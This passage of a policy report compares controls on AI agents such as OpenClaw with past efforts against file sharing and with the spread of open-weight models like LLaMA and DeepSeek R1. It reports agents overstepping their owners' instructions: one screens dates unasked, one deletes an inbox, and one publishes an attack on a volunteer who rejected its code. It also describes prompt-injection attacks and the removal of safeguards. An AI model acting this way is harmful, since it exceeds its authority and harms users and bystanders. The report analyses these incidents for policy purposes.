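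Timing is an imperfect guide to human involvement. An agent will post irregularly without prompting if it runs on a laptop that its owner closes at night, and an owner can dictate the posts of an agent that keeps a regular schedule. Li's best check came from a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to reconnect their agent. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the platform reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing. This is good evidence that those accounts had attentive owners, but weaker evidence that the owners wrote the posts. Wiz's discovery that people could post as agents does not depend on timing.

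The shutdown followed a security failure that could have done more harm than the manifestos. Moltbook's database was open to anyone on the internet. It held login tokens for all 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts. Outsiders could also change posts, so they could have planted instructions for thousands of agents to read. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the data before the repair. Someone could still have copied it, and at least one other researcher had found the flaw independently.

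Wiz contacted Schlicht's team on the evening of 31 January, and the last repair was finished a little over three hours later. Moltbook ran in one place and had an owner who could close the database and cancel every token. OpenClaw's developers had released fixes two days earlier, but most copies in SecurityScorecard's February scan still appeared to lack them.

Agents and their owners also leaked secrets without any break-in. For *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days and found API keys and other credentials in the site's content.

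### MoltMatch

Programmers inspired by Moltbook built dating sites for agents. One of their users, a 21-year-old student in California named Luo, had told an OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook and other platforms. The Taipei Times reported that the agent was soon screening potential dates for Luo, who had never asked it to. Luo was looking for love, but told reporters that the profile the agent had written "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically", according to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026).

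Unlike Luo, who had chosen to run an agent, June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, had no agent and did not use dating apps. But a MoltMatch profile under the name June Wu used Chong's photos. It was the third most popular profile on the site with only nine matches, which shows how small MoltMatch was, but the harm to Chong did not depend on the site's size. It is not clear whether an agent or a person chose the photos.

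### Documented harm and missing counts

Some harm is well documented. OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, so such accidents are not limited to careless beginners. Krebs on Security also describes an attack on users of Cline, an AI coding assistant. The attacker used prompt injection to tamper with an official update, which then installed OpenClaw on thousands of machines without their owners' consent. Updating OpenClaw would not have helped people who did not know they had it. Other cases include malicious skills in the registry and an agent that published an attack on a volunteer for the charting library matplotlib who had rejected its code.

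There is less evidence that attackers have taken over OpenClaw through exposed panels. TechIntelPro reported that the security firm Intruder had seen attackers steal credentials and make agents act without permission, but did not say how many victims there were. Lists of incidents do not show how often this happens, because they mix attacks with demonstrations. A list from MITRE (2026), an American research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, includes a poisoned skill that a researcher made as a demonstration and a flaw that another researcher reported.

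Other harms are predictions. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, Jeremy Turner, who runs the firm's threat research, considers it "pretty safe to say" that someone will try to turn exposed copies into a botnet, a large group of hijacked computers. The prediction is reasonable, but he does not describe an existing botnet. CyberDesserts found 9,993 addresses probing OpenClaw's usual port on 31 March, about a third of them known to be malicious. Other software also uses that port, so the probes may not have been aimed at OpenClaw.

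Nobody has counted the instances that intruders have entered, the money that owners have lost or the files that agents have deleted by mistake. People like Chong, who never installed the software, are also uncounted and would not appear in any scan. Owners may not notice a theft, because an intruder who controls an agent acts through its normal accounts. The firms that issue access tokens are better placed to count stolen tokens, because they can see when someone uses one from an unfamiliar machine.

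## What did the fight against file sharing achieve?

Record companies have been dealing with copies on private computers since 1999. File sharing lets people copy music, films and other files from one another's computers, often without the copyright owner's permission. Unlike most people harmed by OpenClaw, copyright owners had money, lawyers and a clear legal claim. They spent more than 25 years looking for someone they could hold responsible, and economists measured the effect of many of their attempts.

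### From Napster to BitTorrent

Napster launched in 1999. The songs stayed on users' own computers, but the company kept a central index of who had what. According to Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the software sent the names of a user's music files to this index. When someone else searched the index and clicked on a name, the file went directly from one user to the other.

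The index was Napster's weak point. In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), a federal appeals court ruled that the company could be liable if it knew of specific infringing files and failed to act, or if it did not use its power to police the index. According to *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, courts first ordered Napster to block certain searches, such as "Metallica", and then to police everything. Users left as the index shrank. Napster could not comply with the court's order and shut down.

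Gnutella, which appeared in 2000, had no central index. A Gnutella program needed the address of only one or a few other users, and it passed each search from machine to machine. The protocol was also open, so anyone could write a program that used it. Kazaa and Grokster spread the index over some of their users' computers, called supernodes. A court could stop these companies from distributing more copies of the software, but the copies already in use would keep working.

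The companies also had a strong legal defence. In 1984, the US Supreme Court had ruled that Sony was not liable for selling the Betamax video recorder, because people could use it for substantial lawful purposes as well as for infringement. Lower courts applied this reasoning to Grokster and to StreamCast, the company behind the Morpheus program.

The Supreme Court reversed those decisions in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Its ruling, known as the inducement rule, held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows. Ochoa lists the evidence of intent: the companies courted former Napster users, made no attempt to filter out infringing files, and earned more from advertising as use of the software grew. The Court added that the lack of a filter would not have been enough alone. The rule therefore left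 file-sharing software legal but penalised the way these companies had promoted it, and Grokster closed within months.

LimeWire, a popular Gnutella program, lost on the same ground in May 2010. That October, a federal court in New York ordered its owner to disable searching, downloading and uploading, and the company later settled with the record labels for $105 million. But LimeWire was open-source, and within weeks anonymous programmers released a fork called LimeWire Pirate Edition, without the advertising or the company's remote controls. The market researcher NPD found that 9% of American internet users were downloading music from file-sharing networks at the end of 2010, down from 16% three years earlier. Most of those three years came before the order, so LimeWire's closure can explain only part of the decline.

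By then, many people had moved to BitTorrent, which Bram Cohen had released in 2001. It splits a file into pieces, and each user downloads pieces from many others while passing on the ones they already have. At first, this required a tracker, a server that kept a list of the users sharing a file. The tracker held no music or films, and whoever ran it did not have to run the website where people found the file. From 2005, BitTorrent programs could split the list across users' own machines, so they no longer needed a tracker.

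Even so, a newcomer had to find the right file, usually through an index site such as The Pirate Bay. In 2009, a Swedish court convicted four people connected with the site, but it stayed online. Copyright owners were left with three main targets: people who shared files, websites that helped them find or store files, and companies that connected them to the internet.

### Suing and warning users

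The American record industry began suing individuals in September 2003 and had taken legal action against about 35,000 people when it abandoned the campaign in 2008. One student, Joel Tenenbaum, had to pay $675,000 for sharing 30 songs. An early study of the campaign followed more than 2,000 users and found that they shared fewer files after the industry publicised its threats, and that the heaviest sharers cut back most. Most of the music was still available, because one remaining copy of a song can supply everyone else.

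France tried warnings instead. Under a 2009 law, an agency called HADOPI could send two warnings to a subscriber whose connection had been used for file sharing, then refer the case to a judge, who could suspend the connection. Economists found that French iTunes sales rose relative to sales in other European countries, and by more in heavily pirated genres such as rap, which suggests that the law was responsible. But the increase began while the law was in the news, more than a year before the agency sent its first warning, so publicity may have mattered more than enforcement. France dropped the disconnection penalty in 2013.

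*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) summarises this work together with studies of action against websites.

| Action | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits against American users | Files shared | Users shared less, but most files remained available |
| Swedish law that made it easier to sue users | Music sales | Up 36% for six months, then back to normal as enforcement slackened |
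| French warnings | Digital music sales | Up about 25% |
| Warning systems in six countries | Cinema takings | No increase |
| Closure of Kino.to, a German site that linked to films | Legal viewing and piracy | No increase in legal viewing; new link sites appeared |
| Dutch block on The Pirate Bay | Total piracy | No lasting decrease |
| Closure of Megaupload, which stored files | Digital revenue from Hollywood films | Up 6.5–8.5% |
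| Removal of pirated e-books from websites and search results | Sales of the same titles | Up 15% |

Action against users could change their behaviour, but the Swedish result suggests that the effect lasts only as long as people expect enforcement. Such action was also expensive and unpopular. The results of action against websites depended on whether it removed the files or only a way of finding them. Megaupload held more than 25 petabytes of data, most of it pirated. When American authorities closed it in January 2012, links to it on many other sites stopped working, and anyone who wanted to replace it had to upload the material again. Kino.to held only links, which were easy to copy.

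A second study of the Megaupload closure found that cinema takings then rose for large films but fell for smaller ones. One possible explanation is that people who watched small films for free had been recommending them to others, who then paid to see them.

### One blocked site, then 19, then 53

Closing a website usually requires the help of the country that hosts it. Blocking it requires only the internet providers in the user's country to stop their customers from reaching its address. The files stay online, and customers can get around the block by using another site, a copy of the blocked one, or a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from elsewhere.

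British courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which had 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. Danaher and colleagues studied all three rounds using data from a company that pays people to let it record their browsing. They had no unaffected group of British users for comparison, so they compared people by how often they had visited the blocked sites. Someone who had visited fifty times a month lost far more than someone who had visited once, so if the blocks changed behaviour, heavy users should have changed more, after allowing for trends that affected everyone.

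The 2014 data covered 24,620 people over seven months. Visits to the blocked sites fell by 88%. People's use of paid streaming sites rose by about 1% more for each extra monthly visit they had made to the blocked sites before the block. That amounts to an increase of 7–12% across everyone who had used the blocked sites. The 2013 round increased use of paid streaming sites by about 8%, while the 2012 block on The Pirate Bay produced no lasting increase.

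The heaviest users' average monthly visits before and after each round show the difference.

| Type of site | 2012: The Pirate Bay | 2013: 19 sites | 2014: 53 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly blocked sites | 231.2 → 11.7 | 51.5 → 5.0 | 84.7 → 15.6 |
| Other piracy sites | 95.6 → 114.6 | 14.9 → 9.4 | 179.2 → 62.1 |
| VPN sites | 0.6 → 1.7 | 0.1 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Paid streaming sites | 2.7 → 2.0 | 3.9 → 6.8 | 1.0 → 3.2 |

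Danaher and colleagues attribute the contrast to the effort of finding and learning to use a new site. People who lose one site probably know another, but they may not if they lose 19 at once. The researchers also considered whether the larger rounds had frightened people. In 2013, visits fell to unblocked cyberlockers (sites that store files) but not to unblocked BitTorrent sites. Fear should have reduced both, whereas a loss of link sites would reduce only visits to cyberlockers, because the links lead there. The explanation based on effort therefore fits better.

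Another possible reason the later blocks worked better than the 2012 block on The Pirate Bay is that users had a convenient alternative by then. Netflix had opened in Britain only four months before the 2012 block, and people knew it much better by late 2013.

Even in 2012, the heaviest users replaced few of the visits they lost, making about 220 fewer visits a month to The Pirate Bay and only 19 more to other piracy sites. Some would probably have cut back anyway, because their use had been unusually high. Visits also don't show how much people downloaded, since one visit can include any number of downloads. Still, the table does not support the idea that blocking one site has no effect on its users, even though the block failed to get them to start paying.

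The gains from the larger rounds were modest. People who had used the blocked sites were making only about 2.4 visits a month to paid services, so an increase of 7–12% meant one extra visit every four to six months. Danaher and colleagues estimate that the 2014 blocks brought in 44,000 to 60,000 new subscribers across Great Britain, equal to about 2–3% of Netflix's growth there that year. They followed users for only three months after each round, so they could not tell whether the effect lasted. The 2013 result is less certain than the 2014 one because the company released data for only ten groups of users, and a stricter statistical test gave a p-value of 0.08, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

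The research centre behind the study receives money from the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios. In TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, an article about a later study by some of the same researchers, Danaher says the centre guarantees researchers the right to publish their results regardless of what the studios think of them. The group did publish its finding that the 2012 block failed, a result the industry had little reason to welcome.

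### Did file sharing reduce sales at all?

Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by half in the ten years after Napster appeared, and home video sales fell by 27% in the four years after BitTorrent took off. Neither figure proves that file sharing caused the decline. Music revenue may also have fallen because people had finished replacing their vinyl records with CDs, and because online shops had begun selling single songs to customers who would once have bought an album.

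The best-known study to find no effect is *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* (2007), by the economists Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf. Popular albums are both downloaded and bought more, so simply comparing downloads with sales would be misleading. The economists therefore looked for something that changed downloads without directly affecting American sales, and chose German school holidays. German teenagers had more time to share files during the holidays, which made downloading easier for Americans. Using download records from late 2002, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf found an effect on album sales that they could not distinguish from zero.

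Another economist, Stan Liebowitz, objected that comparing albums can miss a decline that affects all of them. Someone who spends evenings listening to downloaded music may buy fewer albums of every kind, including albums that nobody shares. Danaher and colleagues report that the vast majority of later studies find lost sales, with a few exceptions, such as studies of French cinema tickets and of films already shown on television. File sharing therefore probably cost the industry money, though how much is still uncertain. An unpaid download is not always a lost sale, since many people would not have bought the song at any price.

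The availability of legal services also affected piracy. In December 2007, the American broadcaster NBC removed its programmes from iTunes. Danaher and others found that piracy of those programmes rose by about 11% compared with other networks' programmes. When NBC returned to iTunes the next year, piracy fell by less than it had risen, and the fall was not statistically significant, which may be because people who had learned to use piracy sites saw little reason to stop.

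The economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel concluded that Spotify reduced both piracy and paid downloads. They estimated that every 137 streams displaced one sale. At the prices of the time, those streams earned the industry about 96 cents and a sale earned 82 cents, so the industry roughly broke even. Spotify drew people away from piracy without a lawsuit, but it did not bring back the income that record companies had earned from CDs.

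### The darknet argument

Biddle and colleagues had predicted much of this in a 2002 paper. They used "darknet" to mean any collection of networks and technologies for sharing digital content, from Gnutella to students swapping discs, though the word now usually means hidden websites. *Microsoft examines the Darknet*, a news item from that year, reports that they presented the paper at a workshop on digital rights management, the technology sellers use to restrict copying.

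The argument in "The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" rests on three assumptions: anything widely distributed will reach some users who can copy it, users will make copies when it is possible and interesting, and fast connections link users to each other. Copy protection therefore has to stop every user, including experts, because once one person breaks it, everyone else can get an unprotected copy without any skill.

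File sharing needs a way to add files, a network to carry them, devices to play them, storage, and a way to search. Biddle and colleagues thought that legal action could disable only a search system that covered everyone's files, because the other four depended on ordinary technology that was improving anyway. They expected that if the courts succeeded, people would go back to sharing among friends, and popular files would still spread quickly because most people belong to several circles of friends. Sellers would have to compete on convenience and low price, and copy protection might hurt them by making the paid version less useful than the free one.

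File sharing survived, as predicted. During 2013 and 2014, record companies sent more than 163,000 notices of infringement to one American internet provider. Search was the weak point, also as predicted, but courts could do less about it than expected. The Pirate Bay reportedly had 3.7 million British users when the 2012 block began, and most people never had to retreat to sharing among friends.

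BitTorrent also dealt with free riding, which Biddle and colleagues had considered a serious problem. Most Gnutella users downloaded files without offering any, so a small number of machines supplied nearly everything, and copyright owners could target those machines. BitTorrent programs give faster downloads to people who also upload. Together with faster home connections, this made it easy to share films, which Biddle and colleagues had expected only very determined or price-sensitive people to download.

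Their advice to sellers was partly right. Apple removed copy protection from the music on iTunes in 2009, but Netflix and Spotify succeeded with protected streams that customers cannot keep. Most customers accepted this restriction because it was so easy to find something to watch or hear.

The UK results fit the darknet argument better than they may seem to. Biddle and colleagues expected efficient sharing to survive "at least for some classes of user". The British blocks removed no files, and anyone willing to look could still find them. Some people were not willing to look, and a policy that deters them can be worthwhile even if it never affects the most committed users.

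### Cox v. Sony

American copyright owners also tried to make internet providers disconnect repeat infringers. A 1998 law protected providers from some claims if they had a policy of doing so in appropriate circumstances. Sony and other music companies argued that a provider without this protection was liable if it kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

Music companies sued Cox Communications, which has about six million subscribers. A firm working for them had traced shared songs to Cox addresses and sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox sent warnings, suspended accounts temporarily and considered disconnecting a customer after 13 notices. It disconnected only 32 customers for infringement during the period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A jury ordered it to pay $1 billion.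 An appeals court threw out that sum but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to infringement.

On 25 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) holds that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing some customers infringe is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement, as Grokster did, or that the service has no substantial lawful use.

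Two of the nine justices, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but not with the rule. Sotomayor, writing for both, would have kept liability for aiding and abetting possible. She argued that the majority had made the 1998 protection obsolete, since providers no longer face a realistic threat of liability whether or not they act against infringement. Ochoa also criticises the majority for treating a service like a product. Sony had no further contact with a customer who bought a Betamax, whereas an internet provider deals with its customers every month and can stop serving them.

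The decision eased the pressure on other providers. Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that the labels dropped their cases against Verizon and Altice within weeks. RCN, another provider, has asked a court to dismiss what it calls the last major-label case of this kind. Copyright owners can still sue for vicarious liability, which applies when a company profits directly from infringement it could control. The appeals court had rejected that claim against Cox because customers pay the same monthly fee whatever they do online.

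The ruling does not prevent a legislature from giving providers new duties. It also concerns damages, whereas the British providers were carrying out court orders to block particular sites. A court can order a company to help without finding that it did anything wrong.

In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Mann expects lawyers to cite the case in disputes about "errant AI actors" that nobody designed to go astray. They may well do so, but the Court was interpreting copyright law, and its decision does not settle who is liable when an agent deletes files or leaks a password.

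### How far the comparison with agents holds

OpenClaw's code is as hard to recall as a shared song, and LimeWire Pirate Edition shows how soon someone can revive a program after its owner gives up. Closing one registry of skills would be like closing Kino.to, since others could easily copy its contents. The British experience also suggests that acting against several substitutes at once would discourage more casual users than acting against them one at a time.

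An agent is harder to suppress than a file-sharing network in one respect. Napster's users got their songs from one another, so the service became less useful as people and songs disappeared. OpenClaw can manage a mailbox just as well if nobody else runs it.

Agents also have far more lawful uses than Grokster did. Most people who install OpenClaw want help with email or a calendar, and the same action may be harmless or harmful depending on what the owner asked for. The firm working for the music companies could match a shared file to a list of copyrighted songs, but there is no similar list for an agent's actions, and outsiders often cannot tell an agent's actions from its owner's. There is also no equivalent of the record industry with the money to monitor millions of users and sue on behalf of everyone harmed.

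The biggest difference between a music file and an AI agent is that the file keeps working without outside support. A song that someone downloaded from Napster in 1999 will still play, and no record company can stop it. An agent needs a model and working accounts, so the companies that supply them can affect copies already in use.

An agent also needs updates, but withholding them is a poor way to control it. Closing LimeWire didn't make people's songs more dangerous, but if OpenClaw's maintainers had to stop work, existing copies would keep running with their flaws unfixed. Researchers who found new flaws would have nobody to report them to.

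An open-weight model is closer to a song. Once a user has downloaded it, the model is a file on a private disk and will keep working without its publisher.

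## What happened after model weights were released?

In late February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights only to researchers it approved one by one. A week later, in March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the files were soon available through several torrents, and that one user had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

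Meta tried to remove the copies it could reach. On 20 March, it sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a program that downloaded the weights (Meta, 2023). Meta alleged that most forks of the program infringed too, so GitHub acted against all 403 repositories in the network. The program's author replied on 31 March with a counter-notice, arguing that copyright does not cover a model trained on publicly available data. Under American law, a website can then restore the material unless the copyright owner sues. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, GitHub restored it, and Meta does not appear to have taken the matter further. No court therefore had to decide whether copyright protects model weights, and that uncertainty remains for anyone who tries to remove weights by copyright notice.

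Even a permanent removal would have achieved little, because the torrents did not depend on GitHub. The program only made the weights easier to download, much as Kino.to made films easier to find.

In June, two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of a U.S. Senate (2023) subcommittee. In their comparison of the two models, ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone posing as a person's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. The senators accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and stop a few companies from dominating the field, but they thought Meta should have foreseen the leak. Only one of their nine questions was about what Meta had done to limit the damage from copies already in circulation. Most of the others concerned its decisions before the release and its plans for later models, which it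 could still change.

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Six weeks later, Meta released the weights of Llama 2 to businesses as well as researchers, under a licence that prohibited some uses. The following year, it released a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had commercial reasons for these releases. The senators noted that its chief AI scientist had already described open models as key to the company's success.

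### Stable Diffusion and its variants

Stability AI, a London company, released the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The model generates images from a written description and is small enough to run on a home computer. It came with a safety checker, a separate program that blocks images it classifies as sexual. The checker runs on the user's machine, so the user can remove it.

Many people shared image models without the checker. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected image models whose descriptions advertise purposes that hosting sites prohibit or restrict. Only 45 of the 1,141 complete models they collected included the checker.

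Users also fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new examples) to depict particular people. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and produces a small add-on file that anyone with the base model can load. Making one takes a modest set of photographs and a good home computer. Users can then upload the file to a sharing site, and people who download it don't need to know how to train models.

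Civitai was the most popular site for this. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, counted 34,439 variants there tagged "Celebrity" by December 2024. People had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since November 2022, or about 430 times each. Some of the people tagged as celebrities were hardly public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate set of 2,083 hand-labelled deepfake variants, 96% depicted women.

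These figures do not show how many sexual images people made. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants were tagged "sexy", but uploaders had a reason to avoid that tag because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its pages. The rule did not clearly cover the models themselves. Someone can also make any number of images with one downloaded variant, and the count excludes privately shared variants.

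### What payment firms and hosting sites achieved

Civitai removed these variants after pressure from card payment processors. On 22 May 2025, it announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would delete every model and image depicting a real person. It called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish within the week. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, another site, Tensor.Art, announced in July that it was temporarily restricting pornographic and celebrity models, also because of payment firms.

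Payment firms were an effective control point because a site that sells anything needs them and has few alternatives. They also acted faster than a court would have. But the ban they demanded covered harmless portraits and political satire as well as abuse, and the people affected could not appeal to the firms.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to data that University of Zurich researchers collected from the site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that hundreds of users then organised an archive and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, the largest general site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face did not respond to the reporter's questions. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the models still there more than a week after the report.

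About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on one large site, where they were hard to find without knowing about the archive. Copies of the rest may survive on private disks, but a newcomer can't download those. As with the British blocks on piracy sites, the removal probably put off casual users more than committed ones, although nobody seems to have measured how many people stopped.

Wang and colleagues show how incomplete the removals were across eight sites. One of them, CivArchive, lists models from other sites and publishes no rules about content. On 24 April 2025, the day after an earlier tightening of Civitai's rules, CivArchive received a large batch of models from Civitai. By May 2026 it listed 8,318 models that the researchers classed as harmful, and 997 of them were no longer on Civitai. The "harmful" category is broad and includes legal pornography and copyrighted cartoon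 characters. Only 935 of the 23,947 models on all eight sites advertised the likeness of a real person.

The April rules hardly discouraged new uploads. Civitai gained 451 of these models in April and 446 in May. These counts are little evidence of how the ban on depicting real people affected uploads, because it came near the end of May.

CivArchive also depends on Hugging Face, which hosts many of its files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of these files to 424 Hugging Face accounts, so Hugging Face could disable much of the archive by acting against those accounts. Two companies also offered 3,930 of the harmful models through their APIs, which let customers use the models without downloading them. Those companies could stop offering the models at any time.

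Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied how two events in spring 2025 affected deepfake posting. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. A week later, the best-known deepfake site, MrDeepFakes, closed after a service provider dropped it. The researchers followed three other forums for 48 weeks. They used posting in other pornographic categories on each forum to estimate how much deepfake posting there would have been without the two events.

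Deepfake activity rose above the estimate on all three forums. On one of them, the increase started before the events, so users who had left MrDeepFakes can't explain all of it. The study does not measure total activity, which may have fallen if the three forums gained less than MrDeepFakes lost. But deepfake posting on these forums stayed high through the end of September 2025, when the data end, four months after Civitai's ban. If the ban made deepfakes harder to produce, the effect was too small or too slow to show on these forums.

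### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model called R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, and its performance was close to that of the best American models of a few months earlier. DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT licence, which OpenClaw also uses. It also offered a free chat app, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within a week. Governments responded quickly, but almost all of their responses were to the app rather than the weights.

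| Date in 2025 | Government | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Italy | The data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data |
| 31 January | Texas | The governor banned the app from state devices; other states followed |
| Early February | Taiwan and Australia | Both prohibited DeepSeek's products in government bodies |
| Mid-February to late April | South Korea | The privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended |
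| June | Germany | Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful |

These authorities were mainly worried that the app sent personal or official data to servers in China. Someone who runs R1 on their own hardware sends DeepSeek nothing, so this concern does not apply to the weights. The weights were also harder to restrict, because DeepSeek had put them on Hugging Face under a licence that let anyone copy them. By the end of January, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their own cloud services. In February, the American company Perplexity published a version that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors.

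That January, Hawley, one of the senators who had written to Meta, introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology. The bill would have covered the weights, but Congress did not pass it that year.

R1 has 671 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), far too many for a home computer. DeepSeek released several smaller models alongside it that were trained on R1's output and can run on home computers.

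R1 was still unsafe for agents even when data stayed out of China. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a revised version of R1 and found that agents using it were on average 12 times as likely to follow prompt injections as agents using leading American models. That weakness is in the weights, so it affects someone who runs an agent at home as much as a customer of DeepSeek's own service.

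### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what closed models and older technology already allow. A model can help someone do harm without adding to the risk, if the person could have done it just as easily with a search engine. The paper describes a six-step test for marginal risk and applies it to two kinds of misuse.

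| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the threat | Criminals or states look for flaws to exploit | People make sexual images of a celebrity or someone they know |
| Assess the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping programs already exist |
| Assess existing defences | Companies use several layers of security and pay people to report flaws | Social networks can take images down |
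| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Variants can depict a chosen person and need no skill; there are known victims |
| Ask how easily people can defend against it | Defenders can use the same models | Nobody can withdraw the base models, but sites can remove tailored variants |
| State the uncertainties | Defenders must keep better tools than attackers and use them | Released models will remain open to misuse whatever later ones are like |

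Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for software flaws and considerable for deepfakes. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that only one, on child sexual abuse material, had completed all six steps. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), one of the incomplete studies, argued that the risks of releasing some future models could outweigh the benefits. An incomplete analysis may still reach the right conclusion, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged, but it does not establish that open models add to the danger.

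The test is useful partly because it separates the harms that someone can still reduce from those that nobody can. For deepfakes, it pointed to the tailored variants and the sites that shared them, and Civitai removed those variants a year later.

But the test measures a model's risk only at the time of testing, and the release is permanent. A model that adds almost no risk when tested may become more dangerous later, because other people can retrain it or connect it to better tools. Frameworks such as OpenClaw give an old model access to a command line and a mailbox without changing its weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the same objection, using R1 as its example. It argues that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can talk a model out of its safety training, and that further training can also weaken its protections.

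Each release also changes the baseline for judging the next one. If developers compare each new model only with those already available, every release may seem to add little, even when ten releases together have greatly increased what an attacker can do.

Kapoor and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved, and they proposed repeating the test. Open models can improve defences, for example by helping programmers find flaws in their own code. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that the test cannot identify dangers nobody has thought of and does not weigh risks against the benefits of release.

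This is a good reply for an unreleased model, because the company can still act on a bad result. Once a model has been released, people can only use a new test to learn what they need to defend against. The risk management framework proposes setting triggers in advance that require a developer to test more closely as an open model approaches or passes the best closed ones. That would catch a large jump in ability before release, but not what other people add afterwards.

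### The American government's choice

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 30 July 2024. The agency considered restricting the release of weights, monitoring the field while building the capacity to respond, or accepting and promoting openness.

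NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* recommends monitoring open model weights and advises against restricting them for the time being. It calls on the government to collect and evaluate evidence on risks and be ready to act if that evidence changes. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even if it could predict perfectly how models would perform. The agency also offered "relatively little insight" into future models.

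Monitoring faces Collingridge's dilemma because the first clear evidence of serious harm may come from a model that is already public. The NTIA responded that restricting releases on weak evidence would give up known benefits, including cheaper access for small companies and researchers.

American policy then moved towards promoting openness. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open ones. President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office, and his administration dropped the export rule in May. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told agencies to encourage open-weight models, in part so that other countries would build on American models instead of Chinese ones. The plan kept some of the monitoring, including the evaluations of Chinese models by the centre that tested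 R1. The European Union exempted open models from some of the duties in its AI Act.

### Open weights in late 2026

The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap using the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each open model, Raschka compared the date its weights became public with the first date a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

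| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

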